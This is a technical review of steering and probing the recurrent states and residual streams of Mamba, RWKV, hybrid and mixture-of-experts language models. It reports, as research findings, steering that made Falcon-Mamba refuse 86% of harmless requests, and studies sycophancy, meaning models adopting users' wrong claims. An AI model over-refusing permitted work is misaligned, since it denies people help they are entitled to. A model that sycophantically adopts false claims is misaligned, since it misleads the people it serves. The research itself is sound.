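Paulo and colleagues also steered recurrent models by adding a vector to the recurrent state, which they call "state steering". They computed the vector as the same mean difference, but on the state instead of the residual stream. In RWKV-5, the state is a set of matrices, so the steering vector is also a set of matrices. Each Mamba block stores two tensors, the recurrent state and a short record of recent inputs for the convolution. New tokens replace that record within a few steps, so an edit to it can have a direct effect only briefly. A replication should report which of the two tensors it changes.

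An edit to the state can last much longer than an edit to a single input. Take a recurrence with one number as its state:

s_t = 0.9 s_(t−1) + 0.1 x_t

The table shows how much three edits raise the state.

| Edit | At once | After 10 more steps | After 50 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to one input | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.0005 |
| Add 1 to every input from then on | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.995 |
| Add 1 to the state once | 1 | 0.35 | 0.005 |

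Adding 1 to the state has ten times the effect of adding 1 to a single input, because the recurrence multiplies each input by 0.1. Both effects then shrink by 10% per step. The effect of adding 1 to every input grows toward 1 and exceeds that of the single state edit after seven steps. In Mamba, the decay depends on the token and differs between parts of the state, so some parts of an edit fade quickly and others persist.

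Paulo and colleagues used this persistence to steer stories with a single edit to RWKV-5's state, made at the last token before the response. The prompt asked for a story about dogs. Adding a vector from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", with a multiplier of 0.5, produced a story in French. Another vector contrasted the style of a text message with that of a novel. With a multiplier of 1, the model wrote a short, chatty message with hashtags, and with 2 it wrote only "U ok?". They chose these examples as illustrations and reported no success rates, so it is unclear how often such edits work.

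State steering also changed the multiple-choice answers in Mamba and RWKV-5. Using the state and residual vectors together usually had a slightly larger effect than using one alone, but for every behaviour the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, adding the second vector slightly reduced the effect.

### Why the two effects do not add up

Paulo and colleagues suggest that residual steering already changes the state, so editing the state as well adds little. This overlap cannot explain the shortfall by itself. In the one-number recurrence, adding 1 to every input and 1 to the state raises the state by 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04 after ten more steps, which is the sum of the separate effects. Something non-linear in the model or something about the measurement must also contribute.

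Mamba's gates are one possible cause. Because they depend on the input, a residual edit before a recurrent layer can change how fast that layer forgets. If the residual edit raised the gate from 0.1 to 0.3, only 3% of an edit to that layer's state would remain after ten steps, instead of 35%.

Normalisation could have a similar effect in any architecture. If the residual stream has length 10 and an edit adds a vector of length 10 at a right angle to it, the component along the edit is 0.71 after rescaling to length 1. A second edit of the same size and direction raises it only to 0.89.

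The shortfall may also come partly from measuring probabilities. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes an S-shaped relationship between steering strength and the probability of a concept, so increasing the strength has less effect when the probability is already high. Suppose each edit alone raises a probability from 0.85 to 0.95. If the edits add perfectly on the log-odds scale, the two together raise it to about 0.985, a gain of 0.135 rather than 0.20. At low probabilities, the combined gain can instead exceed the sum. Two edits that each raise 0.10 to 0.20 would together raise it to 0.36 rather than 0.30. The curve could therefore explain a shortfall for every behaviour only if the starting probabilities all happened to lie in the range where combined gains fall below the sum.

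A simpler explanation for the shortfall is that the best layer was chosen separately for each kind of edit. Suppose the residual edit changes the probability by 0.10 at layer 30 and 0.04 at layer 36, while the state edit changes it by 0.04 at layer 30 and 0.10 at layer 36. If the effects add perfectly, the joint edit changes it by 0.14 at either layer, but the two best separate results sum to 0.20. The maximum of a sum can never exceed the sum of the maxima, so this procedure can create a shortfall for every behaviour but never a surplus. Paulo and colleagues used the best layer when comparing models. If they did the same here, the shortfall is weak evidence of any interaction inside the model. Repeating the experiment at one fixed layer and measuring log-odds would remove both measurement problems.

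Some edits interfere with each other when combined. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* edited a newer model, Mamba-3, to change an intermediate step in two-step questions. With sign-guarded edits, which always push towards the new concept, changing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, but changing the state and the residual stream together never did. The cause is unknown, though layer selection and an S-shaped curve are both unlikely to explain such a complete failure.

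### Multiplying activations is a different intervention

Mohan and colleagues (ICML 2026) also call their method steering, but they multiply activations by fixed numbers instead of adding a vector. They report an average gain of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks.

In Mamba-130M, they chose layer 20 because their analysis suggested that information passes through a bottleneck there. They selected the 668 of 768 "subspaces" (apparently single coordinates) whose activations varied most across texts. They then set each one to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They multiplied the 435 subspaces that mattered most by 5 and another 155 by 2, amplifying more than three quarters of the layer.

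This procedure never compares text that contains a concept with text that doesn't. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for French and −1 for English. Multiplying it by 5 gives 5 and −5, which strengthens whichever language was already there. Adding 2 gives 3 and 1, which moves both inputs in the French direction. Because scaling doesn't push every input towards the same concept, a benchmark gain from it is not evidence of a concept direction in Mamba.

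The size of the gain is also uncertain. The main results include a 17.5% improvement for Mamba on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But in a table comparing layers, scaling layer 20 gives an IFEval accuracy of 72.5%, the same as the unmodified model. Scaling any of the four neighbouring layers tested reduced it to between 59% and 69%.

### Larger recurrent models and hybrids

Bosco and Srinivasan strongly steered refusal in Falcon-Mamba-7B with a vector computed as the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. When they applied the vector to every prompt, the model refused 86% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful, compared with 12% without steering. This contrasts with the 2024 results, which might suggest that refusal is hard to steer in Mamba. The two studies differ in the model, the prompts, the number of layers steered and how they measured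 refusal, and it is unclear which difference mattered most.

The vector's source was an important factor. Bosco and Srinivasan computed one vector from the residual stream and another from the output of a single layer component, such as the Mamba mixer, before the layer adds that output to the stream. In Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and two transformers, the component vector made the models refuse harmful requests more often, while the residual-stream vector usually did little or made the text break down into repetition.

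In both Falcon-Mamba and the transformer Mistral-7B, adding the same fresh-output vector at the same strength to the residual stream or to the fresh output gave statistically indistinguishable results. A failed attempt to steer with a vector taken from the residual stream is therefore weak evidence that a recurrent model lacks a concept direction. A researcher should also try a vector taken from the mixer's output before drawing that conclusion.

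Steering strength was also part of the problem. In the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, the residual vector increased refusals and left the text coherent when its length was 5% of the residual stream's. At 15%, every response failed the coherence check. Falcon-Mamba also had a narrow range of usable strengths, and at 25% none of its responses were coherent. The automated judge counted incoherent text as compliance, so steering too strongly towards refusal appeared to reduce refusals. Steering experiments on any architecture therefore need to check coherence as well as score behaviour.

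Researchers have published few steering experiments on hybrids, and apparently none on Jamba or Falcon-H1, which combine Mamba-type layers with attention. Bosco and Srinivasan tested one hybrid, Zamba2-7B, and saw the same pattern as in the other models. Vectors from its Mamba outputs and from its attention outputs both increased refusals, while a vector from the residual stream did not. They had only one safety-trained version of Zamba2 to test, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other hybrids.

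*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* compares inserting a word's direction into the residual stream and into the recurrent state of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When prompted to name the inserted concept, the model succeeded in none of 99 trials with residual-stream insertion and 93 of 99 with recurrent-state insertion. The direction came from a Jacobian-based lens, not from contrast pairs, and the prompt already contained the start of an affirmative answer. Residual-stream insertion also nearly failed in the transformer Pythia-2.8B, with 2 successes in 99 trials, so the failure is not specific to hybrids. Recurrent-state insertion does not work in every recurrent model, since it succeeded in none of 99 trials in the original Mamba and 4 of 99 in Mamba-2.

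Two studies have steered Qwen3.5 models. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* steers a model that has experts as well as recurrent layers, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the recurrent layers. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) uses learned weights to spread the added vector over several layers, then checks whether the concept becomes readable inside the model. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5, a common readout, the rank of the concept's word among the predicted tokens, became too noisy to use, but a cosine readout still worked. However, adding a vector to the residual stream normally raises the stream's cosine with that vector by arithmetic alone, so a high cosine counts as successful steering only if the model's output also changes to match.

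No one appears to have run contrastive activation addition on a closely matched hybrid and transformer. Such a test on Olmo Hybrid 7B and Olmo 3 7B would help show whether replacing most of the attention layers makes a concept harder to steer.

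## Reading and editing the recurrent state

Adding a mean-difference vector to the recurrent state can change the text that Mamba and RWKV generate, but it does not show which concepts the state already holds. In 2026, researchers published methods for reading concepts from the state, replacing individual updates to it, and changing how strongly each token updates it, but only some of these methods test for concept directions.

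### What the residual stream leaves out

At any token, the residual stream receives only the part of the state that the recurrent layers read out at that token. Suppose a layer's state stores two values under two keys:

S = v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ

with k_1 = (1, 0), v_1 = (3, 0), k_2 = (0, 1) and v_2 = (0, 5). The layer outputs S q. If the current query q is (1, 0), the output is (3, 0), and nothing about the second value enters the stream. A residual probe at this token can't find the second value, although a later token with the query (0, 1) would retrieve it.

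Reading only the residual stream also misses information in a transformer, because the keys and values of earlier tokens are stored outside it. Finding more information in Mamba's state than in its residual stream is therefore not evidence that Mamba retains more than a transformer.

The recurrent state is also much larger than the residual stream. According to the dimensions in *SpecMamba* (2025), each layer of Mamba-2-2.7B has 80 heads, and each head's state is a 64-by-128 matrix. That makes 655,360 numbers per layer, 256 times the width of the residual stream. *MemJev* (2026) counts about 12.6 million numbers in the state of a 32-layer hybrid model, across its 24 Gated DeltaNet layers.

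An ordinary linear probe easily overfits the recurrent state because the state has so many entries. A single Gated DeltaNet head has 16,384, so a probe trained on 2,000 labelled examples can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Its training accuracy is then meaningless, so the researcher needs to test the probe on held-out examples and compare it with one trained on shuffled labels. The Jacobian lens avoids this problem because it does not use concept labels.

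### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the lens to find concepts that a transformer is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at position t and layer ℓ changes the final stream at position t′, which is either t or a later position. They averaged this over positions and a thousand prompts. To read an activation, they multiplied it by J_ℓ and applied the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

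JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The result is a ranked list of words. The tuned lens learns its matrices by matching the model's final predictions, whereas J_ℓ comes from how the model responds to small changes.

Averaging the derivatives across contexts separates an activation's usual effect from its effect in one text. Suppose the final score of a word is a + b in half of all contexts and a − b in the other half, where a and b are two coordinates of the activation. The derivatives are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their average is (1, 0). The lens keeps a, because increasing it raises the word's score in every context, and drops b. If b encodes a concept whose effect on the output reverses with context, the lens can't detect it.

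The lens also assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. On average, moving an activation along the direction for "Brazil" raises that token's score at the current position or later in the text. The basic lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write.

### A lens for the state

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid applied this idea to recurrent models. They wrote all the numbers of a layer's state as one long vector s_t and fitted two lenses:

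J_full = E[∂Z / ∂s_t]

J_read = E[(∂Z / ∂y_t) C_t]

Here Z is the final residual stream summed over positions, y_t is the output of the recurrence at token t, and C_t is the matrix that maps the state to y_t. The readout-only lens, J_read, counts only the effects that pass through the current output. The full-path lens, J_full, also counts the effects that pass through later states.

If a state entry shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each token, and three outputs remain that each add the entry's current value to the final result, raising the entry by 1 raises the result by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The readout-only lens includes only the first term, 1. If the entry instead shrinks to 0.1 of its value at each token, the full effect is 1.11, and the readout-only value is still 1. The full-path lens therefore gives more weight to entries that decay slowly.

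Both state lenses produce vectors in the same space as the residual lens, so the researchers could add the two readings. A plain sum can fail when one vector is much longer. They therefore also tested a normalised sum, which rescales each vector to length 1 first:

r_joint = r_h / ‖r_h‖ + r_s / ‖r_s‖

where r_h is the reading from the stream and r_s the reading from the state.

### What the lenses recover

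Wang and Reid tested Mamba-1 2.8B, Mamba-2 2.7B and two 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Mamba-3, with the transformer Pythia-2.8B and the hybrid Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as controls. They fitted every lens on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens.

The six families of test prompts cover multi-step questions, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, association and typo correction. Each prompt has a known intermediate concept that is not the answer. For example, a question about the border of the state that contains the Space Needle should lead the model to represent Seattle before it answers "Canada".

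The score depends on how high the lens ranks the intermediate concept at its best layer. A concept ranked first scores 1, one ranked tenth scores about 0.5, and one ranked below 100th scores 0. The table gives the averages for Mamba-2.

| Task | Residual lens | State lens | Both, normalised | Permuted state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Translation | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
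| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The last column is a control. The researchers shuffled the state's coordinates in a fixed order before applying the state lens, so the lens received the same numbers in the wrong places. Taking the best of 63 layers produces some lucky hits, and the control measures how many. The poetry result is weak because the shuffled state reaches half the real state's score. For the other tasks, the real state scores far above the control.

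The comparison with the residual Jacobian lens overstates the state's advantage on some tasks, because that lens works poorly on Mamba-2. In order of operations, the residual Jacobian lens scored 0.460, while the plain logit lens scored 0.647 and the tuned lens 0.666. The state lens therefore leads the best residual method by 0.129, compared with 0.335 over the residual Jacobian lens. In typo correction, however, the three residual methods all scored between 0.279 and 0.303, and the state lens scored 0.706. The state lens beat all three methods in every task family.

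Results for the other Mamba models were similar. The better of the two state lenses beat the residual lens in five of six families for Mamba-1, five for one version of Mamba-3 and four for the other. This comparison slightly favors the state, because the better state lens is chosen separately for each family. The plain sum of state and stream requires no such choice, and it beat the residual lens in at least five families for every Mamba model.

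The residual Jacobian lens beat the logit lens in all six families in Pythia but in only one in Nemotron. Adding the state to Nemotron's residual reading helped in four families. But Nemotron also keeps keys and values in its attention layers, which neither lens reads, and it differs from the other models in size, training and use of experts. These results therefore can't isolate the effect of mixing attention with recurrence.

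### What stays in the state

A concept can stay readable in the state while it is absent from the stream. In the Space Needle question, both lenses found Seattle in Mamba-2 at the end of "Needle". At layer 28, the state lens then ranked Seattle first at every token up to the end of the prompt. In the stream, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 in every layer during "its northern border" and returned at the last token. Probing only the stream mid-sentence would suggest that Mamba-2 had lost the concept.

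Other concepts behave differently. Mamba-2 correctly gave the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, even though "May" never appeared in the state lens's top 100. The word did become readable in the model's stream near the end.

To measure persistence without selecting examples, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words. Near the end of a list, they counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five at any layer. With the state lens, the average was 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in Nemotron, compared with 2.1 in Pythia with the residual lens.

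These counts depend heavily on how many layers the researcher reads. An earlier analysis that used only some of Mamba-1's layers found 0.3 words instead of 7.5. Memory comparisons between models should therefore use similar layer coverage and a permuted-state control.

### Sign-guarded steering

Readable concepts need not be steerable, so Wang and Reid also edited the activations. Let a and b be lens directions of length 1 for a source concept and a target concept, such as Canada and Brazil. A signed edit moves the source component of the activation x over to the target:

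x_signed = x + (x·a)(b − a)

The sign-guarded edit uses the size of that component and ignores its sign:

x_guarded = x + |x·a|(b − a)

Suppose the Canada direction is a = (1, 0) and the Brazil direction is b = (0, 1). For x = (3, 1), both edits give (0, 4), which replaces Canada with Brazil. For x = (−3, 1), the signed edit gives (0, −2), which lowers the Brazil coordinate, and the guarded edit gives (−6, 4), which raises it. Gurnee and colleagues instead exchanged the two coordinates, which turns (−3, 1) into (1, −3) and so also lowers the Brazil coordinate.

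The guarded edit always adds a positive multiple of b − a, so it is ordinary vector steering with a strength that depends on the activation.

In the first test, the prompt asked for a member of a category, such as a country. The edit replaced the model's answer with another member that had ranked below tenth, and counted as a success if the new word entered the top five. It applied to every prompt position across the middle half of the layers.

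| Model | Trials | Stream, signed | Stream, guarded | State, signed | State, guarded | Both, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 446 | 100% | 93% | 7% | 65% | 96% |
| Mamba-2 | 335 | 13% | 87% | 0% | 77% | 99% |
| Mamba-3 | 728 | 96% | 98% | 16% | 91% | 93% |
| Nemotron | 621 | 95% | 97% | 1% | 79% | 100% |
| Pythia | 399 | 100% | 75% | – | – | – |

The guard helped most in the state, where it raised success from at most 16% to at least 65%. Random edits of the same size succeeded there in fewer than 3% of trials. In the residual stream, the guard made a large difference only in Mamba-2, and it did worse than the signed edit in Mamba-1 and Pythia. The paper's main comparison, with coordinate exchange, overstates the guard's benefit in the stream. Coordinate exchange had success rates of 19% to 34% in the recurrent models and the hybrid, and 61% in Pythia.

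The effect of an edit depended on its direction as well as its strength. When the researchers reversed the guarded edit to Mamba-2's state, it never succeeded and the target's rank worsened in all 335 trials. A much smaller edit of fixed relative size moved the target into the top five in only 49 trials, but it improved the target's rank in 332 and worsened it in none.

### Naming a concept without using it

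The lens defines the direction for Brazil by its average effect on the score of "Brazil", so it is not very surprising that an edit along that direction raises the score. The experiment confirms that this still works for large edits and new prompts, but it does not establish that the model uses the direction to represent the concept of Brazil.

Two-step questions test that more directly. If a question asks for a famous physicist's first name and the edit changes Einstein to Newton, the model should answer "Isaac". With guarded edits to both the state and the stream, all four recurrent and hybrid models answered "Newton". Across 90 questions, these models gave the substituted concept itself 37 to 74 times, depending on the model, and the requested answer at most six times. Pythia, edited only in its stream, gave the substituted concept 72 times and the requested answer twice, so the failure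 is not specific to recurrence.

The main exception, already mentioned, is that guarded edits to Mamba-3's state alone gave 16 requested answers, compared with one in each run with random directions. Signed edits with the readout-only lens gave 19. This is modest evidence that Mamba-3 uses some of these state directions in later steps. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, guarded edits to the state alone gave one and two requested answers, about as many as the unedited models gave by chance.

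Nemotron has the widest gap between naming and using a concept. Guarded edits to both the residual stream and the state succeeded in all 621 naming trials but in only one of 90 two-step questions. On the same questions, the signed edit to the stream alone produced 31 requested answers, while the signed edit to the state produced none. Editing Nemotron's state therefore gives strong control over which word the model outputs, as the earlier insertion test also found, but little control over its answer to a further question. The stream and state results are not quite comparable, because the residual edits covered 27 blocks and the state edits covered 12.

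Differences in ability also affect these numbers. Without any edit, Nemotron answered 49 of the 90 original questions correctly, while Pythia and the three Mamba models each answered 19 to 27. A model that can't answer the original question is unlikely to answer the edited one. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), an earlier paper by Wang and Reid, reported 47 successes with signed edits to the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. The later paper lists that model as a transformer, but the preceding Qwen3.5 models are hybrids, so a replication should check the model's layers before using it as a transformer baseline.

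Deleting up to ten lens directions at a time from Mamba-2's state in the middle half of the layers left all 37 initially correct answers correct, so the experiment gave no evidence that the model relies on those directions. As in Jiang's experiments with probes, other copies of the information may have remained, so repeated deletion would be a stronger test.

### Replacing a single write

The Jacobian lens treats the state as a long vector and ignores its matrix shape. *WriteSAE*, by Jack Young, starts from the shape of each update. In Gated DeltaNet, each token writes a matrix of the form v kᵀ, scaled by a gate. This matrix has rank 1, meaning that its columns are all multiples of one vector, v. For example, if v = (3, 1) and k = (1, 2), the columns are (3, 1) and (6, 2).

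The erasing step does not change this. *PACE* (2026) shows that the layer can be written as fading the whole state and then adding one rank-1 matrix, whose value part is the part of the new value that the state does not yet return for the current key.

Young trained sparse autoencoders on the state in which every dictionary entry, or atom, is also a rank-1 matrix, v_i w_iᵀ. Each atom takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384, and it has the right shape to stand in for one write. The substitution test has four steps:

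1. Find a token at which an atom fires.
2. Remove the model's own write at that token.
3. Insert the atom at the strength the autoencoder gave it, and continue the run.
4. Measure how far the final token probabilities move from those of an unedited run, and compare this with deleting the write or inserting a random atom.

In three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the atom disturbed the output less than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. On Mamba-2-370M, the figure was 88.1%.

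Doing better than deletion is a weak test, however. The median disturbance from the atom was 37% of that from deletion in layer 9, but 73% in layer 1 and 71% in layer 17.

The atoms' rank-1 shape may not explain why they work, either. Young also trained an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened state and used the best rank-1 approximation of each dictionary entry. In Gated DeltaNet, this simpler method did as well as the matrix atoms, at 91.4% against 91.3%. The matrix atoms did better on Mamba-2, at 82.9% against 76.3% in an earlier run. On RWKV-7 and the larger Qwen3.5-4B, they were no better than chance. Fewer than 1% of atoms reappeared when Young retrained the autoencoder with a different seed, so individual atoms are a poor basis for matching concepts between models.

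Young suggests that atoms match the model's writes best where those writes have rank 1, and describes Mamba-2's writes as diagonal and RWKV-7's as rank 2. Other papers' descriptions don't fit those labels well. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026), "diagonal" describes how Mamba-2's state decays, not what it writes. By the dimensions in *SpecMamba*, each Mamba-2 head writes a rank-1 matrix, the outer product of a vector of 64 numbers and one of 128. *SANE* (2026) describes RWKV-7's update as a rank-1 addition plus a rank-1 change to how the old state carries over. The weaker results for these models may therefore reflect the shape Young chose for their atoms. Testing rank-1 atoms on each Mamba-2 head would help settle this.

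### When a stored value affects the output

*WriteSAE* also gives a formula for how adding an atom to Gated DeltaNet's state changes the score of a word at a later token:

Δscore ≈ G × (w_i·q_t) × (v_i·u_word)

G is the share of the edit that remains after forgetting, q_t is the query at the later token, and u_word is the word's row in the unembedding. The key part w_i determines when the layer reads the atom, and the value part v_i determines what comes out.

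Suppose the state keeps 0.9 of its contents at each of ten tokens, so that G is about 0.35. If w_i·q_t is 0.5 and v_i·u_word is 2, the edit raises the word's score by 0.35. If a different query makes w_i·q_t equal to −0.5, the same edit lowers the score by 0.35, and if the query is at a right angle to w_i, the score does not change. The effect of adding a fixed vector to the residual stream does not depend on a query in this way.

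Young reports that the formula explains 98% of the variance in measured score changes. But in the appendix, Young fits G numerically for each combination of prompt, atom and word, which makes close agreement much easier. When Young used the formula to choose new edits in advance, it predicted the sign of the change correctly in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.16 with the size of the change. The formula failed on Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B.

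Edits chosen this way can still make a model write a particular word. For words that initially ranked between 100 and 1,000, writing the chosen direction at three successive tokens raised the share of texts containing the word from 33% to 100%. Across all kinds of target word, the share rose from 8% to 25%. On Mamba-2, the same method had no effect in 3,600 trials.

Two further tests on Qwen3.5-4B came closer to steering a general property of the text. Strengthening atoms that fire at sentence boundaries reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while strengthening random atoms, at a higher strength, raised them to 19.0. Strengthening atoms that seemed to respond to names did not change how often the model capitalised words. These results are evidence that edits to the state can control formatting, but not yet that they can control semantic concepts.

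### Changing the write gates

A researcher can also change how strongly a token writes to the state without choosing any direction. He, Xu and colleagues (*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, 2026) used this to reduce sycophancy, here meaning a model's tendency to adopt a user's unsupported answer. They first prompt the model to quote the user's claim and any information in the prompt that is relevant to the question. The model then answers the original prompt with the claim's influence weakened and the information's influence strengthened.

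In Gated DeltaNet layers, the method changes the write gate β_t:

- For tokens in the user's claim, β_t becomes α β_t.
- For tokens in the relevant information, β_t becomes β_t + ρ(1 − β_t).

With the settings for Qwen3.5-9B (α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5), a gate of 0.6 falls to 0.18 for the claim's tokens and rises to 0.8 for the information's tokens. In the attention layers, the method correspondingly changes how much attention these tokens receive.

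On Qwen3.5-9B, the share of answers that followed the user's wrong claim fell from 24.5% to 6.0%. Choosing the same number of tokens at random raised it to 30.2%, so it matters which tokens the method changes. The main experiment also changed attention, so the drop can't be attributed to the gates alone. With the other settings fixed, turning on the gate increase for relevant information raised the share of answers that correctly followed that information from 59.3% to 62.1% when there was no competing claim, and setting ρ to 1 raised it to 67.6%.

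There is better evidence that changing attention alone is not enough to suppress a claim. In Qwen3.5-9B, 24 of 32 layers write to a recurrent state, and hiding the claim from the eight attention layers was not equivalent to deleting it from the prompt. When He and colleagues also set the write gates to zero, 52 of 55 short answers were identical to those the model gave after deletion. Any method that edits only attention in a hybrid model can miss information carried by the recurrent state.

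A gate edit scales whatever a token would add to the state, so it does not correspond to a fixed concept direction. Suppose two claims would add (2, 0) and (0, 2). Halving the gate changes what they add by (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are at right angles even though the two edits have the same purpose. The extra call to the model identifies the claim by quoting text, so reducing sycophancy this way is not evidence that the state has a sycophancy direction.

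He and colleagues also tested a method that does use such a direction, contrastive activation addition on the residual stream. It raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B followed wrong claims from 24.5% to 32.1%. They had chosen its layer and strength to perform well across several conditions, including ones where the model should change its answer, so the result is only weak evidence against a sycophancy direction in hybrid models.

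### What a direction means when the state is a matrix

Reading a concept along a matrix direction D means multiplying the matching entries of D and S and adding up the products. If D has rank 1, so that D = v wᵀ, the result is

⟨D, S⟩ = vᵀ S w

This is the same as reading the state with the query w and measuring the output along v. In the example with two stored values, w = (1, 0) and v = (1, 0) give 3, the strength of the first value. A rank-1 direction combines a query with an ordinary direction in the layer's output. A higher-rank direction is a sum of several such pairs.

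A concept can therefore be linear in two ways, and a model can have one without the other. Suppose every French text stores the value (0, 1) and every English text stores (1, 0), but the key is (1, 0) in half of the texts in each language and (−1, 0) in the other half. Written row by row, the French states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 0), and the English states are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0). Both languages have an average state of zero, so the difference of means is zero and no linear probe on the state can separate them. But French always has the same value direction, and a query that matches the key retrieves it perfectly.

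A failed probe on the flattened state is therefore weak evidence that a recurrent layer stores a concept non-linearly. Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher should also probe the values tokens write and the outputs the layer reads from the state with queries from real text. In *WriteSAE*, three example atoms matched one part of the model's writes closely (cosines of 0.88 to 0.99) and the other part less closely (0.42 to 0.74). This suggests that one part can be more stable across texts than the other, although the paper's notation is inconsistent about which part is the key.

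The direction of a stored item can also change over time. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 use one decay rate for a whole head, so an old item shrinks but keeps its direction until other writes interfere with it. Mamba-1, RWKV-7 and Kimi Delta Attention let different parts of the state fade at different rates. If two entries start at (1, 1) and keep 0.9 and 0.5 of their value at each token, they reach about (0.59, 0.03) after five tokens, which turns the direction by 42 degrees. Mamba-3 also rotates its state from token to token, and Wang and Reid had to correct for this before averaging derivatives.

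A direction fitted right after a concept appears may therefore fail a few tokens later, even if the state still contains the concept. To check for this, a researcher can fit a direction five tokens after the concept and test it at fifty tokens, then fit a new direction at fifty and test that too. If only the new direction works, the concept is still linearly readable, but its direction depends on how many tokens ago it appeared.

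## Testing for linear directions in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer has parts that a dense layer lacks, so researchers can test for a concept direction in more places, and a positive result means something different in each. They can test the residual stream after the layer, the output of a single expert, or the scores the router uses to choose experts.

### Three places to look

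Let u be the residual stream before the experts run and x its normalised copy. The stream after the layer is

h_next = u + Σ_(i ∈ chosen) g_i E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i its routing weight.

A probe on h_next shows whether the concept is readable after the layer, but it doesn't show whether the experts put it there. Because the probe is linear, its reading splits exactly into parts:

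w·h_next = w·u + Σ g_i w·E_i(x)

Suppose w·u is 1.5, and two experts with weights 0.6 and 0.4 have readings of 2 and −1. The experts add 1.2 and −0.4, so the total reading is 2.3. About two thirds of that total was already in the stream before any expert ran.

*The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) points out that the outputs of a single expert in Gemma 4 26B-A4B span at most a quarter of the residual stream's dimensions, because the expert's last step turns 704 numbers into 2,816. A random direction has about a quarter of its squared length inside such a subspace, so the highest cosine any output of the expert can reach with it is about 0.5. A cosine of 0.4 between one expert's concept direction and the stream's may therefore look like disagreement even though it is close to the maximum. Projecting the stream's direction onto the expert's subspace gives the exact limit.

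The router gives each expert a score, z_i = r_i·x, where r_i is a learned vector and x is the token's residual stream vector. OLMoE has 64 of these router vectors per layer and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, so the scores leave out most of what the stream contains. A concept missing from the scores can still be read from the stream.

### Moral concepts in dense and sparse models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of residual streams, using OLMoE, its dense counterpart OLMo-2 1B, and the larger dense model OLMo-2 7B. The concepts are the six "foundations" of a theory in moral psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 40 pairs of sentences with the help of a language model, each pairing a sentence with moral content with a neutral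 one of similar length and structure. Reblitz-Richardson then trained a probe for each foundation and layer on 32 pairs and tested it on the other eight.

All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer in both the dense OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE. The lowest accuracy at any layer was 87.5% in OLMo-2 1B and 81.25% in OLMoE. There were only 16 test sentences per foundation, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. These scores therefore establish only that the concepts are easy to read in both models.

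The angles between the six directions are more informative.

| | OLMo-2 1B | OLMoE | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between foundations, range over layers | 0.216 to 0.274 | 0.219 to 0.287 | 0.193 to 0.244 |
| Share of a dilemma's direction explained by its own two foundations | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| Share explained by two unrelated foundations | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.032 |

The last two rows come from 15 further probes for dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as care and authority. The share is the squared length of the dilemma's unit direction after projection onto the plane spanned by two foundation directions. In all three models, this share is more than twice as large for the dilemma's own foundations as for unrelated ones, though most of the dilemma's direction lies outside both planes.

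The positive cosines mean that the six directions share a component. To check whether any six concepts would also share one, Reblitz-Richardson built matching probes in OLMo-2 1B for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their mean cosine was 0.013. But when different non-moral concepts shared the same set of neutral sentences, the mean cosine was 0.53, because every direction then included the same contrast with the neutral text. The estimator also affects the result; at the first layer of OLMo-2 1B, differences of means gave 0.41 and probe weights gave 0.22. The choice of pairs and the choice of estimator both change the cosines far more than replacing the dense model with OLMoE does, so we can learn little about architecture by comparing studies that differ in either.

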